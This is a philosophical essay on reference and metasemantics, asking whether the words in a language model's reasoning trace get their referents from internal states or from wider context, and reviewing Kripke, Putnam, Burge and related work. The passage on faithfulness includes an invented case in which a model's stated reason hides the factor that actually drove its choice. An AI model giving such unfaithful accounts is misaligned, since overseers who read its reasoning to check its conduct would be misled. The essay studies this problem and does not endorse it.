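# What fixes the referents of a language model's reasoning: its internal states or wider context

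## The question and the concepts it needs

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, using many words that seem to pick out things, such as a file, a person, a rule or the model itself. Philosophers call the relation between a word, as used, and the thing it picks out *reference*, and the thing itself the *referent*. They have argued for well over a century about what makes a human speaker's word refer to one thing and not another. The same question now arises for text that a model produces, and it matters in practice because developers read this text to check what their models are doing.

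Suppose a model's reasoning consists only of the sentence "That one is ruled out, so I will use the other." A reader can tell from it that there were two candidates, that something excluded one of them, and that this is the reason for choosing the other, but not what the candidates were. If a user had asked the model to repair a program with two configuration files, "that one" is probably a file. In a conversation about when to hold a meeting, it is more likely a day. Even "I" depends on context, since a model drafting a letter for somebody writes "I" for that person. Roberts's *Contextual influences on reference* traces the same dependence in descriptions and proper names.

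### How a model writes

A language model works on *tokens*, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026), a survey of the philosophical debates, outlines how the model processes them. The model turns each token into an initially generic list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes in information from other tokens, weighted by relevance. This can let the model link "it" to "class" in "The student chose the class because it was easy". The patterns of numbers that arise during this processing are the model's *internal states*. From them, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The system picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and feeds the longer text back into the model.

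Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this loop as

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

where $S_0$ is the user's input, $M$ is one complete pass through the model, and $\oplus$ adds the new token to the end. Nothing passes from one step to the next except the text. Real systems do store internal states in a cache to save time, but the cache holds only what the model would compute again from the same tokens. So when a model writes "the other", whatever connects those words with the second configuration file must come from the text so far, or from the weights, the fixed numbers that training left in $M$.

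A *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, is the part of this text that comes before the final answer. Developers train models in a separate stage to produce it. It records at most part of the model's computation, because each pass does a good deal of computation but outputs only a single token. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) also reports that better base models can do more reasoning without a written trace.

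### What it is to fix a referent

*Metasemantics* is the study of which more basic facts make a word refer to what it does. This is a different question from what the word refers to. Gross, in *(Descriptive) Externalism in Semantics*, illustrates the difference with the German word "Hund". The claim that "Hund" means dog is descriptive, while the claim that it means dog because of a convention among Germans is about the foundations of its meaning.

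Gross cautions that the foundational question is about constitution, so causes matter only if they are part of what constitutes reference. A molecule is water because of how its hydrogen and oxygen atoms are arranged, however they got there. The distinction is important for language models because training explains how a model came to write "Paris" where it does, but philosophers disagree about whether that history is also part of what makes the word refer to the city now.

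There is also a difference between words having a meaning and somebody using them meaningfully. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) treats these as two separate things for a metasemantic theory to explain. One can grant that "Paris" in a trace refers to Paris while denying that the model refers to anything by writing it.

*Externalism* is the view that reference or content depends partly on facts outside the speaker or system, such as its surroundings, its community or the past of its words. *Internalism* is the view that the content that matters depends only on what is inside the speaker or system. The usual way to contrast the two views is to imagine exact duplicates in different surroundings, which is easier with language models. Suppose two computers run the same model with the same prompt and random seed, and each copy writes, "The config file has the wrong port,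 so I will change it." In the ideal case, their internal states are numerically identical, but each copy is about to change a different file, the one on its own computer's disk.

An externalist concludes that something outside the model helps to fix what "the config file" refers to. An internalist can reply that the copies share all the content that matters, something like *the config file in the folder I am working in*, and that the disk only supplies the file that fits it. Both sides can accept that there are two files, so the case clarifies what they disagree about but does not settle it.

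### Four things called "context"

People on both sides say that meaning depends on context, and the word covers at least four things here.

1. The trace itself. Three lines before "that one is ruled out", the model may have named both candidates.
2. The prompt and the conversation. Engineers call the text available to a model its context window, and Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page of technical documentation, distinguishes it from the much larger body of text used in training. The window can hold up to a million tokens on some models, but it does not always hold everything that happened. Some models keep the traces from earlier turns and others drop them by default, and a long conversation may survive only as a summary. "The option I rejected earlier" can therefore point back to text that the model itself no longer has.
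3. The model's use of the same words across many runs. Suppose a model writes "the light route" whenever it is about to skip a slow test. In one trace the phrase looks like a passing figure of speech. In a thousand traces it looks like a term with a fixed use.
4. The history and surroundings that link words to the world: the people who named things and wrote about them, the training text that carried those names to the model, and the disk, the building or the company in which the model is now at work.

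An *isolated reading* interprets a piece of model text without the prompt, the model's other uses of the same words, its training history, or its surroundings. The reader has at most the trace, and sometimes only one sentence of it. No reading is perfectly isolated, because anyone who knows English draws on the public history of ordinary words. That history is usually enough to identify what "Paris" refers to, but it helps very little with "that one".

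The prompt is hard to place in the dispute between internalists and externalists because it comes from outside the model, yet the model computes its internal states from it. A different prompt therefore produces different states, so an internalist can agree that the prompt matters. If a reader needs the prompt to understand a trace, that is a fact about the reader's evidence and doesn't support externalism.

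The phrase *narrow content* can cause a similar confusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* defines a narrow content of a thought as one that any exact duplicate of the thinker must share, whatever the surroundings. *Wide* content depends partly on those surroundings. Neither term refers to how much text a reader has. A short excerpt does not contain the internal states on which narrow content would depend, so someone who thought that all of a model's content was narrow could still expect to miss most of it by reading the excerpt alone.

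### Fixing a referent, finding it, and giving the real cause

Much of the confusion comes from the verb "determine", which has two senses that Pepp separates in *What Determines the Reference of Names?*. To determine a referent can mean to make a word refer to something, or to work out what it refers to. In ordinary speech, one can happen without the other. Radulescu (2019), in *A Defence of Intentionalism about Demonstratives*, describes an absent-minded lecturer who gestures towards a lot of chairs, one wooden and the rest plastic, and says "That is more than the sum of its atoms". The lecturer means the wooden chair, but the students have no way of knowing this. Radulescu holds that the lecturer has still referred to the wooden chair, despite communicating badly, because the word has its referent whether or not anybody can work out which object it is.

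The philosopher Jeffrey King, whom Radulescu is answering, disagrees. He holds that the referent must be not only what the speaker intends but also what a competent, attentive and reasonable hearer would take the speaker to intend. On this account, what fixes the referent depends partly on how a hearer would identify it. But King has in mind a hearer who is in the room and can see the chairs. The reader of an isolated trace lacks that kind of context, so even on King's account, a reader's failure to find a referent does not show that there was none.

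Whether the stated reason caused the answer is a separate question. Researchers call the degree to which it did the *faithfulness* of the explanation. Suppose a model is comparing job applicants and writes, "I prefer Okafor, who has run a payroll team for ten years." Okafor is one of the applicants, and the ten years are in the file. But the prompt also mentions that the manager likes Okafor. The model still picks Okafor if we delete the payroll experience, but picks someone else if we delete the remark about the manager. The explanation refers correctly to Okafor and the payroll experience, but that experience did not cause the choice. This example is invented, but Levy and colleagues cite several studies in which reasoning text left out factors that had affected the answer.

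The opposite failure is also possible, where a stated reason is faithful but the reader misunderstands it. For example, a model maintaining a company's records writes, "Jordan is not responding, so I will use the backup," and Jordan is a server. The reason is faithful because the server's failure to respond did lead the model to use the backup, and the model would not have done so if the server had been working. But a reader who sees only that sentence would think Jordan is a colleague who has not answered an email. Seeing the line of the prompt that identifies Jordan as a server would have prevented the misunderstanding.

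Sometimes the prompt would not help settle what a sign refers to. Levy and colleagues imagine a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence from the mathematics of counting that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. The program adds ten to each result before writing it down and subtracts ten whenever it reads a number back. It therefore writes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, then subtracts ten from the last number and reports 42. The written numbers drive the calculation, but anyone who takes them at face value will misunderstand it. It is less clear what the "15" refers to. If reference comes from the public language, the "15" refers to fifteen, and the program uses it as a code for five. If reference comes from the role a sign plays inside the system, the "15" refers to five. A complete description of how the program works would not settle which view is right, which is a good reason to keep questions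 about causes apart from questions about reference.

### The candidate answers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) sorts proposals about how words refer in human speech into four models. A word may refer through a description that fits only one thing, or through a chain of uses that leads back to an original naming. It may also refer through a rule that takes the circumstances of utterance and returns an object, or because the speaker intends it to. Applied to a language model instead of a human speaker, these proposals and their relatives give several candidate answers to what fixes the referents of its reasoning.

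One answer is that internal states fix the referent. On this view, "that one" refers to the first file because the model's computation at that point is tracking the first file. The tracking fixes the referent, as an intention does for a person, though it is disputed how far such a state counts as an intention. A related view, conceptual role semantics, starts from meaning rather than reference. Millière and Buckner explain that it takes a concept's meaning to come from its role in a wider network of inferences. Text contains plenty of evidence about that network, but it is uncertain whether a model that learns to predict text acquires the inferences or only imitates them.

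Others think reference depends on the public language. Mandelkern and Linzen, in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), argue that a word refers because its natural history connects it to its referent in the right way, not because of the speaker's beliefs about the referent or experience of it. If that is right, a model could use "Paris" to refer to Paris through other people's dealings with the city, much as a schoolchild who has never been there does.

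The setting of use is the natural candidate for fixing the referent of a word like "I" or "now". The philosopher David Kaplan proposed rules that determine the referents of such words from the circumstances of utterance. The setting may also fix the referent in some uses of "that", if those uses refer to whichever object is most prominent in the conversation.

*Interpretationism* instead holds that the best overall interpretation of a system determines what the system means. Millière and Buckner report that Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald turned to this view to account for names that a model invents, which no earlier speaker could have passed down. For example, a model might name part of a picture it has just drawn in typed characters.

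Finally, there may be no single answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts theories that use one mechanism for every referring word with theories that allow different mechanisms for different kinds of words. It also reports more radical positions, including Richard Kimberly Heck's doubt that a word has any objective reference beyond what the speaker and the listener each take it to refer to. Ethan Nowak and Eliot Michaelson reply that speaker and listener can both be wrong, as when two people bet on whether a remark will be true and somebody has to settle the bet. On their view, the referent depends on the question one is asking. If different kinds of words can have different mechanisms, even "That one is ruled out, so I will use the other" might need two, a rule for "I" and something in the model or the conversation for "that one". A personal name in the next line could require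 a third.

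## Arguments that names and kind words depend on facts outside the speaker

Until the 1970s, the leading account of names was *descriptivism*, which goes back to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell. It holds that a speaker associates a description with a name, and the name refers to the one thing that fits the description. If a speaker thinks of Aristotle as the teacher of Alexander, then "Aristotle" in that speaker's use refers to whoever taught Alexander. The speaker's description sets the condition that the referent must meet, and facts about the world determine who meets it.

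Descriptivism has its attractions. If a friend says that Boris likes to party, and you know two people called Boris, you ask which one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the answer "the former prime minister" seems to settle the question. Descriptivism also explains how it could be news that Hesperus, the evening star, is Phosphorus, the morning star, when both names refer to Venus. A speaker can associate a different description with each name without knowing that one planet fits both.

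Later descriptivists, such as John Searle and Peter Strawson, replaced the single description with a cluster of beliefs. Kripke, in *Naming and Necessity*, compares this to a vote among properties, in which some may count for more than others. Let $\varphi_1, \dots, \varphi_n$ be the properties that the speaker believes the bearer of the name to have, and let $w_i$ be their weights. The name then refers to the one object $y$ for which

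$$\sum_i w_i\,[\varphi_i(y)] > \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i w_i$$

where $[\varphi_i(y)]$ is 1 if $y$ has the property and 0 if it does not. If no single object wins, the name refers to nothing.

Such a rule might give the meaning of the name, or it might only fix which object the name stands for. Kripke thinks the stronger version, on which the rule gives the meaning, is easy to refute. Aristotle might have died in infancy and done none of the things we credit him with, and he would still have been Aristotle. That is hard to make sense of if "Aristotle" means "the man who did most of those things". This argument does not rule out the weaker version, which Kripke challenges with the Gödel case.

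### Gödel, Schmidt and the chain of communication

Many people know only one thing about the logician Kurt Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagines that a man called Schmidt actually did the work, and that Gödel got hold of the manuscript and got the credit. By the cluster rule, when these people say "Gödel", they refer to Schmidt. Kripke finds this plainly wrong. He holds that they refer to Gödel and believe something false about him.

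The story is fanciful, but ordinary ignorance produces similar cases. Many people know Giuseppe Peano only as the discoverer of the Peano axioms for the natural numbers. Richard Dedekind apparently found them first, and Peano credited him in a footnote, but people who say "Peano" still refer to Peano, not Dedekind. Other speakers know too little to single out one person. Someone may know only that Richard Feynman was a famous physicist, which is equally true of Murray Gell-Mann, and still use "Feynman" to refer to Feynman. Even if no prophet was ever swallowed by a big fish or preached at Nineveh, "Jonah" may still refer to a real man about whom people later told false stories.

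A descriptivist can try a safer description, such as "the man to whom people commonly attribute the theorem". Kripke objects that this is circular if everybody uses it. People cannot attribute a theorem to Gödel until they can refer to him, so at least some people must refer to him in another way. Deferring to a particular person does not always work either. Suppose a speaker picked up "Cicero" from people who meant the Roman orator, but now wrongly believes the name came from Jones, who uses it for a German spy. The description "the man Jones calls Cicero" picks out the spy, although the speaker is still talking about the orator.

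Kripke's alternative starts with an initial naming, which he calls a baptism. Parents name a baby and talk about her to their friends, who pass the name on to others. Someone far down this chain can use the name to refer to her without being able to describe her or remember where they heard it. The actual chain determines whom the name refers to, whatever the speaker believes about it. Mandelkern and Linzen mean this kind of history when they appeal to a word's natural history.

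The speaker's intentions still matter, however. Kripke requires each person who receives a name to intend to use it with the same reference as the person who passed it on. If I hear "Napoleon" and decide to give the name to my pet aardvark, my use has a causal link to the emperor but does not refer to him. A speaker could also privately decide to use "Gödel" for whoever proved the theorem, and would then refer to Schmidt, but Kripke claims that most of us don't do this.

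He calls this a better picture, but not a theory. It takes for granted the intention to keep a reference, so it does not explain reference in terms of something else. He also doubts that his conditions are sufficient. Suppose a teacher tells a class that George Smith squared the circle, using a neighbour's name chosen arbitrarily. It is not clear that the pupils have a false belief about the neighbour, even though a chain runs back to him.

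### How "Madagascar" changed its referent

The philosopher Gareth Evans produced a harder case in 1973. Michaelson (2022), in *The Vagaries of Reference*, tells a slightly simplified version. "Madagascar" was once a name for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo heard it from sailors and meant to use it for whatever they used it for, but he came to believe that the place was an island. Readers of his *Travels* took over the name and the mistake, and European mapmakers drew a large island with that label. Around 1500 the Portuguese captain Diogo Dias, blown off course, came upon a large island in roughly the right place and took it to be Madagascar. (In fact his crew first called it Saint Lawrence, and the name on the maps moved to it some time later.)

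Each speaker meant to use "Madagascar" as earlier speakers had, and nobody set out to rename anything. If an unbroken chain of such intentions fixed the referent, the name would still refer to part of the mainland, but it now refers to the island. Evans also imagined someone swapping two newborns after their mothers had named them. Decades later, each name surely refers to the adult who has answered to it all along.

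In an addendum to *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke accepts the judgement about Madagascar and traces it to the social purpose of names. We use names to communicate with other speakers, which ordinarily gives us a reason to keep to the received use, but here a widespread present intention to refer to the island overrides the distant link to the mainland. He adds that a full account would have to separate an intention to use a name for an object from a mere belief that the object alone has some property. That distinction keeps "Gödel" from coming to refer to Schmidt. *Madagascar revisited* (2014) similarly explains the difference by contrasting beliefs and intentions about a particular thing with those about whatever fits a description. Sailors on the beach can mean *this island*, whereas ordinary speakers who credit Gödel with the theorem have no thought about Schmidt in particular.

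Evans drew a different lesson, closer to descriptivism. He proposed, roughly, that a name refers to the main source of the information speakers associate with it. Most of what people now believe about Madagascar comes from the island. Most of what they believe about Gödel, including the false part, comes from Gödel rather than Schmidt, because Gödel took the credit. On this view, the referent depends on where the speaker's beliefs came from rather than what they are true of, so it still depends on history.

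Michaelson defends the causal account by giving up the assumption that whatever fixes an utterance's referent must happen before or during the utterance. Events often gain features from what follows them. Louis Armstrong's improvised vocals on "Heebie Jeebies" were the first scat singing partly because others took up the style. In the same way, Dias's mistaken use can count as an unintended baptism because a settled practice grew out of it. If that is right, two speakers with the same past and the same thoughts might refer to different places because of what other people did later. The case therefore counts against the claim that an unbroken chain is sufficient to fix a referent, but it gives little support to the view that facts inside the speaker fix it.

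### Twin Earth and "arthritis"

*The Meaning of "Meaning"* (Putnam, 1975) makes a similar argument about words for kinds of thing. This extends the case beyond names, which might be special because parents can give a baby almost any name they like. Putnam was arguing against a pair of traditional assumptions. The first is that knowing a word's meaning is a matter of being in a certain psychological state, where the state is *narrow*, which means that it doesn't require anything besides the thinker to exist. The second is that a word's meaning fixes its *extension*, the set of things it is true of.

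Putnam imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and taps has a long and complicated formula, which he shortens to XYZ, instead of H₂O. The liquid looks and tastes like water, and people there speak English and call it "water". In 1750 nobody on either planet knows the chemistry. Oscar lives on Earth, and his double on Twin Earth matches him in feelings, thoughts and inner speech.

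1. Oscar and his double are in the same narrow psychological state.
2. In Oscar's mouth, "water" is true of H₂O and not of XYZ. In his double's mouth, it is true of XYZ and not of H₂O.
3. So a narrow psychological state does not fix the extension of "water".
4. If knowing a meaning were a narrow state, and meaning fixed extension, a narrow state would fix the extension of "water".
5. So at least one of the two traditional assumptions is false.

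An obvious objection to the second premise is that "water" may have covered both liquids in 1750, since a speaker then would have called a glass of XYZ "water", and that chemists later narrowed the word. Putnam replies that people teach the word by pointing at samples and meaning *the same liquid as this*. It may take an indefinite amount of science to find out whether two samples are the same liquid. On his account, a speaker in 1750 who called XYZ "water" was making a mistake that nobody could yet detect.

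A more pedantic objection to the first premise is also possible: human bodies are largely water, so Oscar and his double could not be physical duplicates. Putnam's example of trees avoids this problem. He could not tell an elm from a beech, and his idea of each was the same, a common deciduous tree. Yet when he used the words, "elm" still referred to elms and "beech" to beeches. He then imagines a Twin Earth where the two words are swapped, so that his molecule-for-molecule duplicate there means beech by "elm". He concludes that meanings "just ain't in the head".

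Reference in the elm case depends on other people, unlike in the case of water in 1750, when neither planet had experts. Putnam calls this reliance on experts the division of linguistic labour. Many people wear gold rings and very few can test for gold, but everyone can use the word "gold" because someone in the community can test for it. A layperson learns the word without learning anything that would fix its extension.

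Both examples are about what words apply to. *Individualism and the mental* (Burge, 1979) extended the point to what people believe, using a word that does not name a natural substance. A patient has many true beliefs about his arthritis, but fears that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient accepts the correction and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

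1. Before the correction, the patient believes that he has arthritis in his thigh.
2. He could have had exactly the same physical history, sensations and habits of speech in a community where doctors and dictionaries apply "arthritis" to various other rheumatoid ailments as well, so that his use is correct.
3. In that community, neither "arthritis" nor any other word he knows means arthritis, and he has no beliefs about arthritis.
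4. So what he believes depends partly on his community and not only on what is inside him.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* calls this view *social externalism*. A critic can attack the first premise. Perhaps the patient has his own, wider idea of a disease, which he wrongly labels "arthritis", and has that same idea in both communities. The best evidence against this is that Burge's patient gives up his diagnosis when the doctor corrects him, whereas someone who had merely picked the wrong label could say so and keep the diagnosis. Still, one conversation is weak evidence of what a person had in mind beforehand. McKinsey argues that Burge's cases do not show that every ascription of a belief depends on the believer's community, and that what they do show poses no serious problem for individualism, the view Burge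 opposes. The argument is stronger for the public word than for the private belief, because even a critic of this kind can agree that the *word* "arthritis", as the patient used it to the doctor, did not apply to anything in his thigh.

### Narrow content and its limits

An internalist can accept these verdicts about words and still hold that Oscar's and his double's thoughts share narrow content, which depends only on their internal states. But this content is hard to specify, because "water is wet" seems to describe Oscar's thought and not his double's.

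David Chalmers's definition makes use of *scenarios*. A scenario is a complete way that the actual world might turn out to be, for all one can tell by reasoning alone, with a mark to show who and when the thinker is. For each scenario, we suppose that things really are that way and work out, by ideal reasoning, whether the thought is true. Its narrow content is the resulting function from scenarios to truth values. A word has a similar function, from scenarios to the things it picks out. If $N$ is the function for "water", then

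$$N(\text{Earth}) = \text{H}_2\text{O}, \qquad N(\text{Twin Earth}) = \text{XYZ}$$

Oscar and his double have the same $N$. Their words differ in extension because their planets feed different inputs into it.

This handles Twin Earth well. For elms and beeches, the function has to include some deference, so that "elm" picks out the tree that people around the thinker call by that name. Deference also explains the patient's case, since his word means whatever the doctors in his community use it to mean. Kripke's worry about circles applies here too, and the answer must be that some people, such as botanists, do not defer.

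The name "Gödel" is a harder case. To get the right man, the function for the name has to pick out roughly whoever stands at the start of the chain by which the name reached the thinker. *Naming and Necessity* argues against a descriptive version of this idea on the grounds that only people who had mastered a theory of reference would think of such a description, and that the theory, not the speaker's knowledge of the description, would explain how the name refers. Chalmers can answer that a narrow content need not be a description anybody could state, and that it shows up in how people judge cases. For example, a speaker who hears the Schmidt story says that Gödel was a fraud, not that Gödel was a man called Schmidt.

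Narrow content can be made to fit all of these cases, including Madagascar, if scenarios contain enough history and perhaps enough of the future. But $N$ alone never determines a referent. The definition supports the claim that duplicates share something worth calling content, and it makes their referents depend on where they are.

### Chomsky's doubt about reference

Noam Chomsky's objection is more radical. He doubts that a science of language has any use for a relation between words and things in the world. Greg Kobele's lecture notes *Chomsky 1992 (Part 4)* quote his argument. In "He thinks the young man is a genius", the word "he" cannot refer to the young man. The same restriction holds when we replace "the young man" with "the average man", even though no average man exists. A theory can therefore explain the restriction by relating words to items in a mental representation, whether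 or not anything in the world corresponds to those items.

Gross discusses a related example, "This book weighs 2 pounds and is a best-seller", which seems to require one thing that is both a physical copy and an abstract work. Externalists can reply that no such hybrid is needed, because a copy counts as a best-seller when it is a copy of a work that sells well. They can also analyse "The average American has 2.3 children" as a claim about the number of children divided by the number of Americans. These replies handle the examples one at a time, and they do not show that linguists need a general relation between words and the world.

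Chomsky also thinks the cases are weaker evidence than they look. In his view, "reference" as philosophers use it is a technical term, and people have no more intuitions about it than about a technical term in physics. They do have judgements about what Oscar is talking about, but sometimes chemical sameness seems to matter and sometimes everyday similarity does. About elms, Chomsky says he might sometimes defer to an Italian gardener with whom he shares only the Latin names. This fits poorly with Putnam's picture, in which the expert and the layperson belong to one linguistic community.

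Kobele doubts that the question is technical, since we can ask in ordinary English whom or what someone is *talking about*. That seems right for the Gödel case, where anyone can understand the question. But Chomsky does not deny that people refer to things, only that expressions stand in some fixed relation to things apart from the circumstances in which people use them. His internalism is about what a science of language should study, so it does not support the idea that a speaker's internal state is enough to fix what the speaker refers to.

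### Knowing what one is thinking about

People ordinarily know what they are thinking without investigating their surroundings. But if what Oscar thinks depends on his surroundings, he may seem to need to inspect them to know his own thoughts. McKinsey (1991), in *Anti-Individualism and Privileged Access*, argues that externalists cannot keep both this dependence and the ordinary kind of self-knowledge. Let $E$ be the proposition about the outside world that makes Oscar's thought depend on his surroundings, for example that water exists.

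1. Oscar knows by reflection alone that he is thinking that water is wet.
2. That he is thinking this conceptually implies $E$.
3. Nobody can know $E$ by reflection alone.

Here "conceptually implies" means that Oscar could deduce $E$ using only further premises he can know by reflection. But then he could learn by reflection alone that there is water, which contradicts the third proposition.

Donald Davidson had answered the general worry by distinguishing a thought from our descriptions of it. We may describe Oscar's thought by relating it to water, but the thought is still in his head, where he has access to it. McKinsey objects that Oscar would then know only that something was going on in him, which could just as well be indigestion. According to McKinsey, Burge's defence relies on a weaker kind of dependence, like Oscar's dependence on his mother. Oscar could not have existed without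 her, but he cannot deduce her existence by reflection. McKinsey accepts this, but replies that externalists cannot mean this kind of dependence, since every state of Oscar's would then count as wide simply because he had a mother.

Many externalists reject the second proposition instead. Oscar would need evidence about the world to know that "water" names a real liquid with a common nature rather than, say, several different liquids. If so, he cannot make the deduction by reflection alone. This is a reasonable answer, but externalists who accept it must abandon the simple claim that anyone who understands the word "water" can see that thoughts about water depend on water.

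The slow-switching case is a second puzzle, and it does not need the premise about deduction. While Oscar is asleep, someone moves him to Twin Earth and leaves him there for years. At first his thoughts are still about H₂O. Many externalists think that after enough time around XYZ, his word "water" and the thoughts he expresses with it come to be about XYZ. He notices no change. If he cannot tell the new thought from the old one, how can he know which he is having?

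Burge replies that Oscar cannot be wrong when he thinks, "I am thinking that water is wet", because this reflective thought contains the first-order thought, along with whatever concept it uses. If the concept is of XYZ, the reflective thought is about XYZ too, and it is true. Paul Boghossian objected that if Oscar later learns of the switches, he may be unable to say which thought he had on a given day, although he has forgotten nothing, which suggests he never knew. A defender of Burge can answer that the change of surroundings also changed what Oscar's memories are about, so he lost the knowledge without forgetting in the ordinary sense.

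I find it hard to see how to settle that exchange without first deciding what kind of knowledge is at issue.

Oscar can always report his thought correctly, even though he cannot tell its object from the alternatives. Similarly, Putnam could correctly say that he was thinking about elms without being able to tell an elm from a beech.

### Surveys about Gödel and Schmidt

All of these arguments rest on judgements about cases, and for a long time most of those judgements came from philosophers. In 2004 Edouard Machery, Ron Mallon, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich tested some of the cases on students. Psychologists had reported differences in how East Asians and Westerners think, and the four suspected that judgements about reference would differ too. They compared 31 Western undergraduates at Rutgers University in New Jersey with 41 Chinese undergraduates at the University of Hong Kong.

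The students read four stories in English, two modelled on the Gödel case and two on the Jonah case. One story in each pair used Western names and the other used Chinese names. In one story, John knows of Gödel only as the man who proved a famous theorem, but Gödel had stolen it. Students then said whether John, when he uses the name, is talking about the person who discovered the theorem or the person who took the manuscript and claimed the credit. They scored a point for each answer that agreed with Kripke. On the two Gödel stories, the Western students averaged 1.13 points out of 2 and the Chinese students 0.63. On the two Jonah stories, the averages were 1.23 and 1.32, which did not differ significantly.

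The disagreement within each group is as important as the gap between the groups, which drew most of the attention. Tossing a coin would give an average of 1, so the Western students were far from unanimous about a case that many philosophers had thought obvious. In *Against Arguments from Reference*, Mallon, Machery and colleagues conclude from both kinds of variation that philosophers should stop using theories of reference to draw substantial conclusions in other fields.

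Critics mainly objected that the question was ambiguous. "Talking about" can mean what a name stands for or whom the speaker has in mind, a distinction Kripke himself had drawn. If I see Jones in the distance, mistake him for Smith and say that Smith is raking the leaves, in a sense I refer to Jones, but "Smith" is still Smith's name. It was also unclear whether participants should answer from John's point of view or that of the narrator, who knows about the theft. American participants' answers changed when researchers made the point of view explicit. A later study controlled for this ambiguity and still found a difference between American and Japanese participants.

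Another worry was that the Hong Kong students had read the stories in English. A study that gave Cantonese speakers in California new stories in Cantonese did not find the kind of difference the 2004 survey had suggested. Machery and others then gave Chinese participants a Chinese version of the Gödel story and got results similar to the original ones. On balance, the evidence favours some real variation in judgements about the Gödel case, but the size of that variation depends on the wording, and it doesn't carry over consistently to other cases.

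Philosophers also dispute how much this finding matters for Kripke. Stanley (2008), in *What Kripke Should have Said*, points out that the Gödel case is only one of many arguments against descriptivism, and sees little wider significance in the finding. Speakers who know almost nothing about Feynman can still ask who he is, and the cluster rule has trouble explaining this whatever people think about the Gödel case. Machery, Mallon and colleagues, in *If Folk Intuitions Vary, Then What?*, reply to other critics that most of the objections don't address the argument they made.

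Judgements about cases are good evidence of how people are disposed to use a name when they learn something surprising, and a theory of reference cannot ignore those dispositions. The judgements are weaker evidence of what makes a name refer. If two groups disagree about Gödel, they may follow different rules for names, in which case both could be right about their own speech. Or they may follow the same rule, and one group may be misdescribing it. We cannot separate these possibilities by asking people in a questionnaire whom John is talking about. What people do with a name after a real discovery of this kind would be better evidence. Mathematicians, for example, did not transfer Peano's name to Dedekind.

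## Arguments about whether names in model output refer

Suppose a language model writes, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." If "Peano" refers to Giuseppe Peano, the sentence is false, because Kurt Gödel proved the theorem. If the name refers to nothing, the model has not made a mistake about anyone. Philosophers disagree about whether the name refers, and most argue from what Kripke and Putnam concluded about how people's words refer.

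A thought experiment shows how much reference depends on the model's internal states under each view. Engineers swap the internal states that accompany the names "Peano" and "Gödel", so that everything the model learned to associate with Gödel now goes with "Peano". The edited model then writes the same sentence about incompleteness. "Peano" in its output might now refer to Gödel, which would make the sentence true, or it might still refer to Peano.

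### Ants, Luke and the history of a word

Mandelkern and Linzen open *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* with a comparison adapted from Putnam. Ants crawling through the sand at a picnic happen to make a pattern that looks like a sentence making a false claim about Peano. At the same time, Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends a text message with the same sentence. He had never heard of Peano until he read a one-sentence article that made the claim. The ants have not said anything, but Luke has said something false about Peano.

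As in Kripke's Gödel case, the speaker's knowledge cannot explain the difference, because Luke's only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead. Luke might also guess that people in Peano's day called him "Peano", but this could be false too. Even if their contemporaries had called both men "Georg Kreisel" and the names we use came later, Luke would still be referring to Peano.

Mandelkern and Linzen explain the difference by the word's natural history, the chain of uses that leads back to Peano from Luke's message but not from the ants' pattern. Their argument about models runs roughly as follows:

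1. Luke's "Peano" refers to Peano, although Luke has no experience of him and no true belief that singles him out.
2. So reference does not require such experience or beliefs. What grounds it is the natural history of the word.
3. The text from which a model learns is made up of words with natural histories, and not of bare shapes.
4. If the model's use of "Peano" continues that history in the right way, its "Peano" refers to Peano too.
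5. Present-day models seem to continue it, since they use language with people in apparently ordinary ways.

They offer the last step only as a first impression that further argument could overturn. They mainly argue against the claim that a system that has only received strings of symbols cannot produce words that refer. They leave aside whether the model *itself* refers to anybody.

In an earlier version of *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, the question was whether the model belongs to a linguistic community whose use of the name "Peano" leads back to Peano. In the published version, the question is whether the model's own use of the name leads back to him, and the model's apparent membership in the community is a reason to think it does. The second question is easier to answer yes, because a chain of uses might pass through something that belongs to no community, as a chain of copies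 can pass through a photocopier.

If membership does matter, it may require a speaker to draw the usual inferences, for example from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree". Mandelkern and Linzen see little difficulty here, because connections between words are what a language model learns best. They also don't think isolation from the world rules out membership. They imagine Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with anyone is through a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" and, in time, the sentence about Peano. Most people would presumably accept that he has referred to Peano. The case is good evidence that isolation alone does not prevent reference, but it is weaker evidence about models, because Izzy has a human mind and can presumably intend things.

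On this view, the engineers' edit does not change the referent. Like Luke, the edited model associates the name with information that fits Gödel, but the name still reached it through a history that begins with Peano.

### Whether history is enough

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, attacks the second step, in particular the claim that natural history grounds reference. He calls this claim naive externalism and acknowledges that Mandelkern and Linzen do not explicitly endorse it. His objection relies on *contrastive explanation*, the idea that "Why P?" is always short for "Why P rather than Q?" According to the philosopher Peter Lipton, a good answer cites a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. For example, paresis develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and only in about one in ten of them. If José never had syphilis, John's untreated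 syphilis explains why John has paresis and José does not. It does not explain why John has paresis and another untreated patient does not.

The history of the word "water" gives a good explanation of why it refers to H₂O on Earth rather than to XYZ, because XYZ played no part in that history. But all the water that anybody ever pointed at or talked about contained oxygen, so the word's history leads back to oxygen as well as to H₂O and doesn't explain why the word refers to one rather than the other.

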